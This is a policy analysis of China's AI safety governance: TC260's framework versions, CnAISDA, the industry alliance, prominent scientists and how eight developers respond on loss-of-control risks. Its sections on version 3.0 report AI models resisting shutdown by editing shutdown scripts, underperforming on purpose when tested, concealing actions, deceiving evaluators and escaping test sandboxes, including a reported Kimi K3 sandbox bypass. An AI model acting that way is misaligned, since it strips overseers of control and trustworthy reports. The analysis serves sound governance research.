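In version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework (the state framework), TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, warned of models that rewrite shutdown scripts. Ten weeks later, Concordia AI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro had done this. TC260 has revised the framework every September since 2024. The first version treated loss of control as a remote scenario, while the third describes recent incidents. Of the eight developers, only DeepSeek has published much that resembles a response.

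### Who writes the framework, and for whom

TC260 works under the CAC's guidance. For version 3.0 of the framework, it brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, companies and other research institutes, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The announcement doesn't name the companies. Alibaba and Huawei appear in the acknowledgements of version 2.0, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

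The framework has no legal force, so the CAC can't fine Zhipu for ignoring it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as a "toolbox" that prepared the ground for more detailed rules. AGORA's database entry, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, classifies that version as applying mainly to the private sector.

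Foreign governments are also part of the framework's audience. According to the introduction to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), TC260 wrote version 1.0 partly to implement China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. TC260 also publishes an English translation of every version. However, Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mostly for domestic use. The CAC launched it at China's annual Cybersecurity Week, although the United Nations General Assembly met a week later, and version 1.0 had already led to Chinese technical standards. The framework is therefore a good candidate for bringing the diplomats' language into companies, if any document does.

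### From a future scenario to recent incidents

In version 1.0 of the framework (September 2024), TC260 wrote that it could not rule out future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. In version 2.0, a year later, it added that this might follow a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. Both summaries come from a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Version 2.0 also introduced a principle called "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

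In a commentary on the CAC's website, quoted by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the principle a "major leap" and wrote that the framework was meant, among other things, to protect humanity's long-term survival. The CAC published the commentary, which suggests that it didn't object to this reading. Wang's laboratory also studies such risks, so it has an interest in their being seen as important.

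Version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, keeps the principle and adds more specific text. In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 warns that AI has begun to show a tendency to speed up its own development through "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps make better AI. The committee asks whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance.

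Under the principle, TC260 calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, so that AI stays "always under human control". Xi had listed the same four measures and used the same phrase at the Shanghai conference two months earlier. Xi also borrowed from TC260, which was already using categories in 2025 that match his distinction between inherent and secondary risks. Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina, took that distinction as a possible sign of concern about flaws in model design.

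The most important change is in the list of inherent risks, the ones that come from the model and not from its users. TC260 now includes models that break rules to finish a task, obtain permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop when told to, and changed or disabled the shutdown script to carry on with their task.
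- Some recognised a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better verdict.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment to raise their scores and intruded into real systems outside it.

A second box describes advanced models that completed simulated cyberattacks on their own and got past the limits of their test environments. TC260 doesn't name the models. The last example closely resembles the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, but the Straits Times reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had already bypassed a British AI Security Institute sandbox in August.

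None of this defines loss of control. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese literature. It derived two senses from ordinary usage: the system stops operating according to set rules or human wishes, or people lose the ability to manage it. The examples in the first box fit the first sense. An agent that edits one script has broken a rule, but its operators can still unplug the machine. Version 1.0's scenario fits the second sense, and a developer could prevent many small violations without doing much to prevent that scenario.

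### What TC260 asks of developers

Version 2.0 has the clearest countermeasures. Its appendix on trustworthy AI starts with human control, recommending that people keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system. For "extreme situations", TC260 suggests circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when something goes wrong, and "one-click control", which lets a person intervene at once. Geopolitechs also mentions version rollback, which lets developers return to an earlier model if a new one misbehaves.

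These measures suit hosted models but not downloaded copies, which a developer can't switch off. In version 3.0, TC260 acknowledges part of the problem, noting that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because their safety mechanisms are hard for outsiders to audit.

Version 2.0 of the framework also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. Under version 3.0, which keeps these factors, measures should match the grade. A model would thus get a lower grade for suggesting recipes than for controlling a power station. A hospital or an electricity company can apply this grading because it knows what it is using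 the model for. It is much harder for Zhipu or Moonshot to apply when they publish weights, because they can't know how the copies will be used.

The longest appendix to version 3.0 covers managing the risks of agents. It takes up nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages, compared with three for the appendix on grading and two for the one on trustworthy AI principles. The main text sorts agent risks into misuse of identities and permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. Most of these are familiar security problems. Stealing an agent's password would not cause a loss of control in the sense used in version 1.0, although an agent drifting from its goal might.

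The CAC and other agencies had issued separate guidelines on agents in May 2026, asking developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and leave users the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, much like version 2.0's appendix.

Version 3.0 gives model developers about two pages of guidance on research and development, followed by guidance on deployment, operation and use. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes an intended system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Li also wants the tests to change as the technology does.

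### Which measures the companies adopted

The table compares the main provisions with what the eight developers have published or publicly done. "Words" means a company has stated a similar aim or option. "Procedure" means it has described a test, rule or step that it takes. "No trace" means no public match is known. The last row, on misuse, is included for comparison.

| Provision and version | DeepSeek | Zhipu | Alibaba | Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu |
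|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard against self-copying and power-seeking (1.0, 2.0) | Procedure: tests before open release | No trace | No trace | No trace |
| Guard against deception and refusal of instructions (3.0) | Procedure: tests of ability and tendency | Procedure, but only against cheating in cyber tests | No trace | No trace |
| Leave final decisions to people (2.0) | No trace | No trace | No trace | No trace |
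| Build circuit breakers or one-click control (2.0) | No trace | No trace | No trace | No trace |
| Be able to return to an earlier version (2.0) | Words: may switch to another version | No trace | No trace | No trace |
| Match safeguards to graded risks (2.0, 3.0) | Procedure, with tiers of its own | No trace | No trace | No trace |
| Combine self-assessment with outside checks (3.0) | Procedure | Procedure, for cyberattacks | No trace | Procedure at Tencent: outside tests of Hy4 |
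| Keep knowledge of weapons out of training data (2.0) | Procedure: filters dangerous material | No trace | Words, for cyberattacks | Procedure at Moonshot and words at Tencent, for cyberattacks |

DeepSeek has by far the most matches, and most of them come from a policy summary that stayed online for less than a day. It had also done some relevant technical work before the summary appeared, including methods against reward hacking by agents, in which a model earns its reward in training by cheating at the task. Concordia AI covered these methods in October.

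The two rows without any match are about systems in use, so a safety policy may be the wrong place to look. Some of these companies probably sell products that leave the final decision to a person, such as an app that asks its user before it sends money. But a confirmation button does little against a model that has learned to edit the program that displays it. To address that risk, a developer would need to test whether its stopping mechanism still works when the model resists. Fangcun and Concordia AI have published more about this than any of the eight companies.

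More companies have responded to misuse than to loss of control. Four of the eight have some match in the last row, although three of those matches concern hacking rather than the nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge that TC260 had in mind. Hacking already harms people and makes headlines, and a company can reduce it by removing data.

### Did DeepSeek get its ideas from TC260?

The details of DeepSeek's policy suggest that it drew on a source other than the state's framework, although it was published 80 days after version 3.0 of the framework and both documents deal with deception, self-improvement and models that resist control.

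Version 2.0 of TC260's framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, while DeepSeek lists only chemical and biological weapons. TC260 grades risks by intelligence, use and scale, while DeepSeek compares its models with those of its rivals. DeepSeek's red lines come from the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its term "systemic risks" appears in the EU's Code of Practice. DeepSeek would probably have borrowed more of TC260's vocabulary if it had mainly wanted to show obedience.

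The timing also doesn't support the simple account that the framework prompted developers to act. TC260 had been warning of AI that copies itself and seeks power since September 2024, but DeepSeek published no loss-of-control policy for more than two years, and its earlier transparency page didn't cover the subject. Version 3.0 of the framework may still have mattered by making the topic safer to discuss in public. A Chinese company takes less political risk in admitting that its model might resist shutdown after a state committee has written that models do.

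Companies can also influence the state. Developers took part in the drafting and know more than officials about how their models fail, so a shared phrase might have started with them. They might also have pushed for provisions they could easily meet. However, Alibaba helped draft version 2.0 but has published no matching measure on loss of control, so taking part in the drafting evidently doesn't mean that a company will adopt the result.

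A third possibility is that TC260 and the developers drew on the same research. TC260 attributes its examples to industry reports, and tests of shutdown resistance and deception were well known outside China before version 3.0. Showing that the framework itself changed a company's practices would require more distinctive evidence, such as a developer adopting the five risk levels, citing a numbered provision or describing a one-click control that it built after September 2025. No public document from the eight developers is known to contain such evidence.

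### How high the risk ranks

State bodies disagree on how urgent loss of control is. CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, ranked it fairly low in a report on 24 November 2025, ten weeks after version 2.0 of the framework. According to Concordia AI, CAICT set priorities by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is.

| Priority | What CAICT puts there |
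|---|---|
| High | Severe and likely harms that already occur in current systems |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities |
| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, and risks of limited scope |

CAICT rated loss of control as extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and advised long-term monitoring and technical preparation. This approach is reasonable for assigning a ministry's inspectors this year, but it compares risks of very different sizes poorly. As an invented example, if a data leak has a 90% chance of happening in a given year and does one unit of harm, while a loss of control has a 0.1% chance and does 10,000 units, the expected harm is 0.9 units from the leak and 10 from the loss of control. CAICT's method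 also counts the technology's immaturity twice, because immaturity is one of the main reasons for a low likelihood.

The ranking applied to AGI, whereas version 3.0 describes behaviour in models that people already use. By CAICT's own variables, an agent disabling its shutdown script should now rank higher than medium to low, because this has happened repeatedly in tests. CAICT may already be giving the risk more weight, since its February 2026 benchmark includes loss of control.

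The CAC's side of the government said more about AI risks in September 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter reported on the 10th that the regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks, and version 3.0 of the framework came out on the 14th. On the 13th, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Addressing Chen's concern about foreign models requires better defences for Chinese networks, but it doesn't require a Chinese developer to test whether its own model follows instructions.

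Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC centre that helped write version 3.0, told 央广网 that the gaps most in need of attention were routine testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails, followed by coordination on data security and personal information. Loss of control was not on the list, though better tests of guardrails would also help against a model that does not follow instructions. In the text itself, TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" and counts foreign export controls among the safety risks because they can cut off supplies of chips.

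According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the prevailing view among Chinese policymakers is that AI is powerful but governable. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but officials "haven't made up their mind". That fits the evidence better than the view that the state is deeply afraid of runaway AI, or that it mentions the risk only to please foreigners.

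### A yardstick without markings

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues that companies have good reason to follow version 3.0 even though it isn't mandatory. In an interview with state television, carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. A company that meets the standard may also win customers' trust.

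This is plausible in China, where the CAC must approve a chatbot before launch and has wide discretion. A developer that wants quick approval will try to guess what officials care about, and the CAC's published framework gives some indication. TC260 can also turn guidance into standards, as it did with the labelling of AI-generated content.

The opposite view is that the framework commits nobody to anything. Sheehan and Singer stress that version 2.0 is not a binding regulation and that Beijing gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". Wen's yardstick also needs specific thresholds before anyone can use it. An inspector can check whether 90% of a chatbot's answers are free of the 31 listed risks, but "preventing loss of control" comes with no comparable number, so the inspector couldn't tell Baidu how many shutdown failures in 100 tests would be too many. No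 regulator is publicly known to have delayed or penalised a model over loss of control.

The best evidence about Wen's argument comes from the compulsory rules, and it is discouraging. The national standard for chatbot assessments, which came into force in November 2025, omits its predecessor's warning about deceptive and self-copying AI. Six weeks earlier, TC260 had expanded its warnings about the same dangers in version 2.0 of the framework. The state had become more worried about loss of control, but a developer's next chatbot could pass the assessment without a single question on it.

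## The China AI Safety and Development Association as a link between diplomats and companies

The compulsory chatbot assessment doesn't cover loss of control, so some other body has to convey foreign concern about that risk to companies. CnAISDA seems the obvious candidate because it represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes and several of its members test AI models. But no developer belongs to it, and there is no public evidence that it has changed how any developer trains, tests or releases a model.

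### Eight institutions and no director

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that works on reducing AI risks, often by testing models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, an international network of these institutes, with ten members, held its first meeting in San Francisco. China was not a member, although some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025).

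In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan writes that foreign experts had told China it would need its own safety institute even to be considered for an invitation. Several Chinese groups wanted to become that institute. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that purported to represent a Chinese safety institute. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy also competed to control the new body. With a coalition of existing institutions, the government did not have to choose among the contenders.

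CnAISDA launched on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Its members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and two think tanks under the industry ministry (CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development). Tsinghua listed the same eight members in July 2026.

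CnAISDA had no publicly announced director when it started. Its address and phone number are at Tsinghua, and its best-known figures are the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, all of whom work there.

CnAISDA's relationship to the government is also unclear. Fu said it had government support. According to Concordia AI, in July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who runs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), became the first official to confirm this publicly. Sheehan heard that CnAISDA comes under the NDRC without formally being part of the government. This is hearsay, but it is consistent with Huo's appearance. None of CnAISDA's eight members belongs to the CAC, which approves chatbots.

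### How it differs from a safety institute

Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff by 2025. In June 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described CnAISDA as a network that doesn't test models itself.

A network can do serious work, and Canada, France and India have chosen similar structures. An agency doesn't necessarily have much power either. America's CAISI has no authority over model releases and relies on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the agency to temporarily stop publishing evaluations.

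But CAISI has its own testers, and American developers give them access to models. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart published results on Kimi K3. If CnAISDA wanted to test Kimi K3, it would have to ask a member such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which could run the tests just as well without CnAISDA.

### What a bridge would have to carry

If foreign governments wanted assurance that Chinese AI agents will let people switch them off, a go-between would have to turn that request into a test with a pass mark, persuade someone who can delay DeepSeek's releases to adopt it, and later check that the company had run it. DeepSeek would have to report how its models performed, and someone would have to verify the report and get it to China's negotiators.

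The table compares these steps with CnAISDA's public record up to late 2026.

| Step | CnAISDA's record |
|---|---|
| Hear what foreign governments and institutes want | Yes, at events in Paris and Shanghai |
| Turn it into tasks for developers | Partly: a restated industry pledge, without limits or pass marks |
| Persuade a developer to adopt them | No known case |
| Check that the developer has done so | No known case |
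| Obtain test results or incident reports from developers | No known arrangement |
| Brief China's negotiators | Possible through its experts, but no confirmed case |

A closed meeting or a phone call would leave no public trace, so the last four rows may be too harsh. Asia Society thinks CnAISDA has good relations with leading Chinese laboratories. It also finds that Chinese testers lack the close working ties with developers that CAISI has built in the United States, and good relations alone won't give a tester access to an unreleased model.

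### From Paris to Shanghai

In Paris, CnAISDA presented a six-point initiative that calls for the means to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", which would matter a great deal to companies that publish weights. Yet Fu argued in a newspaper article that week that open models make problems easier to detect, even if they are more vulnerable to misuse. The initiative's English text also proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that could cause a catastrophe. The Chinese text asks only for early warnings (进行预警), so it gives developers no threshold to test their models against.

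The initiative is addressed mostly to governments, scientists and safety institutes, and companies appear mainly as partners in sharing information. The Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) lists the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by American developers, among the organisations represented at the launch, but no Chinese developer.

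One speaker, Tang Jie, did have ties to a Chinese company. He co-founded Zhipu, but he spoke as a Tsinghua professor and called for safety strategies at the level of the model, the individual and the nation. Zhipu's deadline for publishing a safety framework had passed the day before he spoke, and it still hadn't published the framework in December 2026. This suggests that personal ties weren't enough to connect the diplomacy to a developer, even the one that should have been easiest to reach.

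CnAISDA's biggest public event was a three-hour plenary session at the World AI Conference in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, it was the conference's first main session to focus explicitly on safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At the same session, CAICT and others presented the revised industry pledge, which CAICT runs. The pledge is less specific than Yu's warning and mentions only misuse in "high-risk scenarios".

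CnAISDA also held panels that summer on topics such as verifying compliance with AI agreements. In AI Frontiers' view, many in the audience were hearing these ideas for the first time. This exposure has some value, but the follow-up with companies went through CAICT and the AI Industry Alliance.

The 2026 event was smaller and more technical. On 18 July, the day after Xi's speech, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting in Shanghai on testing, standards and critical infrastructure. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) puts attendance at more than 70, including foreign embassy officials and delegates from Britain, the United States and Singapore. It also lists people from "enterprises" but names none of them, so it is unclear whether any frontier developer attended.

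Yao described his team's work on automated evaluation, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model". Maturity models usually grade how well developed an organisation's procedures are. If CnAISDA asked Zhipu or Moonshot to be graded and published the results, it would partly serve as a link between diplomats and companies. So far it has promised further research, standards work and dialogue, but no targets for developers. As far as is publicly known, it has not published any model evaluation of its own.

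### Its place in the talks with Washington

China's delegation to the first AI talks with the United States, in 2024, came from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the NDRC, the CAC and the party's foreign affairs commission. CnAISDA did not exist yet. The September 2026 round took place within trade consultations, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) covers their meeting. CnAISDA had no publicly known role in that round.

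CnAISDA could still have influence behind the scenes. He Lifeng, China's chief negotiator, used to run the NDRC, and according to Sheehan a protégé of his runs it now. If CnAISDA does come under the NDRC, Yao or Xue could get a warning to He through a few intermediaries.

Some ideas from people close to the network have also appeared in the talks. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which later co-hosted CnAISDA's Shanghai meeting, proposed exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. By November the two governments had plans for both. But Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, which is not a CnAISDA member, made similar proposals the same week as Xiao, so the ideas were also circulating outside the network.

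Negotiators need information from companies as well as expert advice. A Tsinghua professor can explain why AI agents resist shutdown, but can't tell He Lifeng whether an unreleased ByteDance model has done so unless ByteDance has disclosed it.

The incident channel makes this gap more serious. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, CnAISDA would have been a natural contact, since it calls itself that institute's Chinese counterpart. There is no public information on whether anyone contacted it. Asia Society notes that none of CnAISDA's leading figures has formal authority to negotiate, though it considers them the most likely source of technical expertise for an official channel. Asia Society hopes the talks will lead China to concentrate testing in a smaller group of members with real powers.

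### The case that it could still matter

Singer and colleagues were more hopeful in June 2025 than this record might suggest. They argued that CnAISDA gives a platform to people who seem sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, and that Beijing could later use it as a basis for domestic testing, especially if a serious accident drew attention back to safety. They also thought ideas can spread between countries without a treaty, as when the Seoul commitments inspired a Chinese version.

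That last example is real, but it isn't evidence that CnAISDA links diplomats and companies, because CAICT and the industry alliance had organised the Chinese pledge seven weeks before CnAISDA's launch in Paris.

The authors also suggested that CnAISDA's circle might be influencing China's leaders, citing Xi's call for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. This is possible, since Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. But the expert who briefed the Politburo that month was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not in the network. Zheng warned publicly in July that self-improving AI could exceed human control, so the leadership had at least one other source for such concerns.

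Singer and colleagues also listed substantial obstacles. They thought Chinese leaders, who put economic growth first, had probably backed CnAISDA mostly to take part in discussions abroad. The US government was wary of technical cooperation and had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. For companies, the biggest problem seems to be CnAISDA's outward-facing mandate. In October 2025 it still had no Chinese-language website, so Chinese developers looking for guidance there would have had to read it in English.

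They proposed using the July 2025 conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home, based on how seriously leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. Premier Li Qiang called for human control of AI there, and a new website showed that five more companies had joined the industry pledge. But none of the five was a frontier developer, and the pledge's revised text still set no limits. In October the same authors wrote that CnAISDA had "so far taken little substantive action" on potentially global risks.

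### The industry alliance has the companies

The AI Industry Alliance of China is older and much closer to developers. A group of institutions led by the NDRC founded it in October 2017, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET. The alliance's members include companies, and it works closely with CAICT, so the two appear together below.

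| | CAISI (United States) | CnAISDA | Industry alliance with CAICT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Government centre | Network of eight institutions | Industry body and ministry think tank |
| Ties to developers | Voluntary testing agreements with five | None formal | Membership and signed pledges |
| Tests models | Yes | No, but some members do | Yes, through CAICT |
| Has asked companies to report on their safety practices | Not known | Not known | Yes, with a deadline |
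| Can block a release | No | No | No |

Officials also meet the companies through the alliance. SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) reports that industry leaders, CAICT's president and a deputy director-general from the industry ministry attended the February meeting in Beijing. CSET found that Chinese industry alliances can also help bring party officials and committees into the governance of private members. Its example is an alliance in Guangzhou, so the finding doesn't show that the AI alliance has done this at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

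CAICT belongs to CnAISDA and works with the alliance, which makes it the most plausible link between foreign safety institutes and Chinese companies. It can hear a proposal at a CnAISDA event and put it to developers through the alliance. It can also pass what it learns from developers to the industry ministry, which took part in the 2024 talks. If CnAISDA closed, foreign institutes would lose a convenient contact, but most of this route would remain and developers would probably notice little difference.

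Even the alliance has fairly weak control over companies. At least four signatories were missing when CAICT collected reports on the pledge, with no known penalty, and Moonshot never signed it.

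## Whether China's safety-minded scientists speak for the companies

CnAISDA's best-known figures are scholars, and foreigners interested in Chinese AI safety keep meeting the same few of them. Some have warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI. Whether they also speak for Chinese developers depends on what "speak for" means, and it can mean three different things.

Someone with a mandate from a company can make promises that bind it, as a lawyer can for a client. Someone who shares the managers' views is a good guide to what the company thinks, even without any authority. Someone with influence can change what the company does. An outside engineer whose test every developer uses has influence, even if no developer shares the engineer's fears or would let the engineer negotiate on its behalf.

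### The five scientists foreigners meet most

Some of China's safety-minded scientists appear at Concordia AI's safety forum at the World AI Conference. Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou Bowen and Zeng Yi took part in July 2024, according to *Concordia AI holds the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum* in the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter highlighted five speakers for the 2026 forum, including Zhou and Xue Lan, and none of the five was from a developer. The posts below come partly from Concordia AI and the World Internet Conference (2026), where Zeng and Xue are working on a report about frontier AI risks.

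| Scientist | Post | Ties to companies or the state | On severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Computer scientist at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Taught the founders of Megvii, which signed the Chinese industry commitments | Signed a call to prohibit superintelligence |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Chair professor at Tsinghua | President of Baidu until 2019 | Signed the same call, and a 2023 statement on extinction risk |
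| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua | Advises the State Council | Co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks |
| Zeng Yi | Dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Served on a United Nations advisory body on AI | Signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chairs TC260's AI safety working group; once led AI research at the retailer JD.com | Wants standards to anticipate frontier risks |

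Yao and Zhang are regulars at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its makers about these abilities.

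Two months later, Yao, Zhang and Xue helped write *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. In October 2025, Yao and Zhang signed the Future of Life Institute's call to ban the development of superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

These fears are probably sincere. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, years before Beijing began promoting human control of AI abroad. But the scientists don't all think the danger is close. In a December 2025 lecture, Zhang put truly autonomous and adaptable AGI 15 to 20 years away. He was more worried about other near-term risks. He said the threat of misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had already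 risen from "low" to "medium", and that interacting agents would create unpredictable chains of failures.

None of the five is known to have a mandate from any of the eight developers. Four of them, all but Zeng, sit on the 14-member steering committee of a safety report written after an international meeting in May 2026. That report, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), states that contributors speak for themselves and not necessarily for their organisations. The committee includes Chris Meserole of the American-founded Frontier Model Forum but nobody from a Chinese developer, though Alibaba's Liu Dapeng is among the wider group of contributors.

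Wang Jian comes closer to linking the companies with safety diplomacy. Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, signed a 2024 declaration urging cooperation on AI safety risks, and joined the United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI in February 2026. But since 2023 Wang has run Zhejiang Lab, a research institution set up by the provincial government. Panel members also serve in a personal capacity, so Alibaba could disown anything Wang says on the panel.

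### What company leaders have said and signed

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has the most ambitious public position. At the company's Apsara conference in September 2025, he said that AGI was now a certainty and only a starting point. He said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence that would improve itself and surpass humans in every area. Alibaba had already planned to spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

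Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, didn't say that AI should improve itself without human approval, so his speech doesn't strictly contradict the Beijing red lines. But about four weeks later, Yao and Zhang, two of China's most prominent safety advocates, signed the call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which Wu calls the goal.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, seldom speaks in public. In interviews with the Chinese outlet Waves in 2023 and 2024, Liang talked about reaching AGI, staying open source and the shortage of advanced chips, but not about losing control of AI. Liang's opinion matters more to DeepSeek than any professor's. Yicai reported in November 2026 that Liang remained in control of the company as 31 investors in a large funding round became known.

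Chen Deli, one of Liang's researchers, was gloomier at a state-backed internet conference in November 2025. Chen was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, and said technology companies should defend the public. Chen's main worry was that AI would take people's jobs, a serious concern but a different one from Yao's.

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, came much closer to the scientists' position by signing the Beijing red lines in 2024. The China Media Project notes that Zhipu regularly sends representatives to international safety gatherings. But the framework Zhipu promised in Seoul is still overdue, and the company warned investors about regulatory risks in its prospectus.

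Yan Junjie of MiniMax used "alignment" in a more commercial sense at the Shanghai conference in 2025. He argued that no single company would monopolise AI, partly because developers align their models to different goals, such as being a reliable programmer or a pleasant companion.

Moonshot, led by Yang Zhilin, signed no safety pledge, yet it gave up more by removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training than Zhipu did by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Signing a pledge has been a poor predictor of which developer would make a sacrifice, though with so few companies this may be chance.

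### ByteDance's safety department

In October 2026, ByteDance's model research unit, Seed, set up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, obtained the internal email and reported that no other Chinese frontier laboratory had a standalone department of this kind. Most had left such work to company-wide compliance teams, according to *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* (杨, 2026). This fits Graylin and colleagues' finding that Chinese developers treat safety as compliance.

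The new department will work on subjects similar to the scientists' own. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) lists safer agents, dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and unintended model behaviour. The staff will write specifications for model behaviour, build safety tests, train models to follow the specifications and monitor risks. They are also supposed to work openly with outside researchers and evaluators.

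ByteDance's Seed advertised for 10 researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, and promised them computing power comparable to what its frontier model teams have, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Keeping this promise would mean giving up valuable computing power, but nobody outside the company can yet check whether ByteDance has done so.

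The department will include more than the 10 recruits. 杨 reports that Seed's Responsible AI team and some of the people working on chat are moving into it, but not how many. The department is easy to confuse with ByteDance's "AI data and safety" unit, which TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described in August. That unit mostly finds, generates and cleans training data. It has about 1,000 people, according to KrASIA's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, so counting them as safety staff would greatly exaggerate ByteDance's safety effort.

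The head of the new department, Yan Lin, reports to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed. This puts the safety staff close to the people training the models, which is useful if they want to change a model before it is finished. But the manager who hears their objections is also responsible for releasing the model. There are no reports that Yan can stop a launch.

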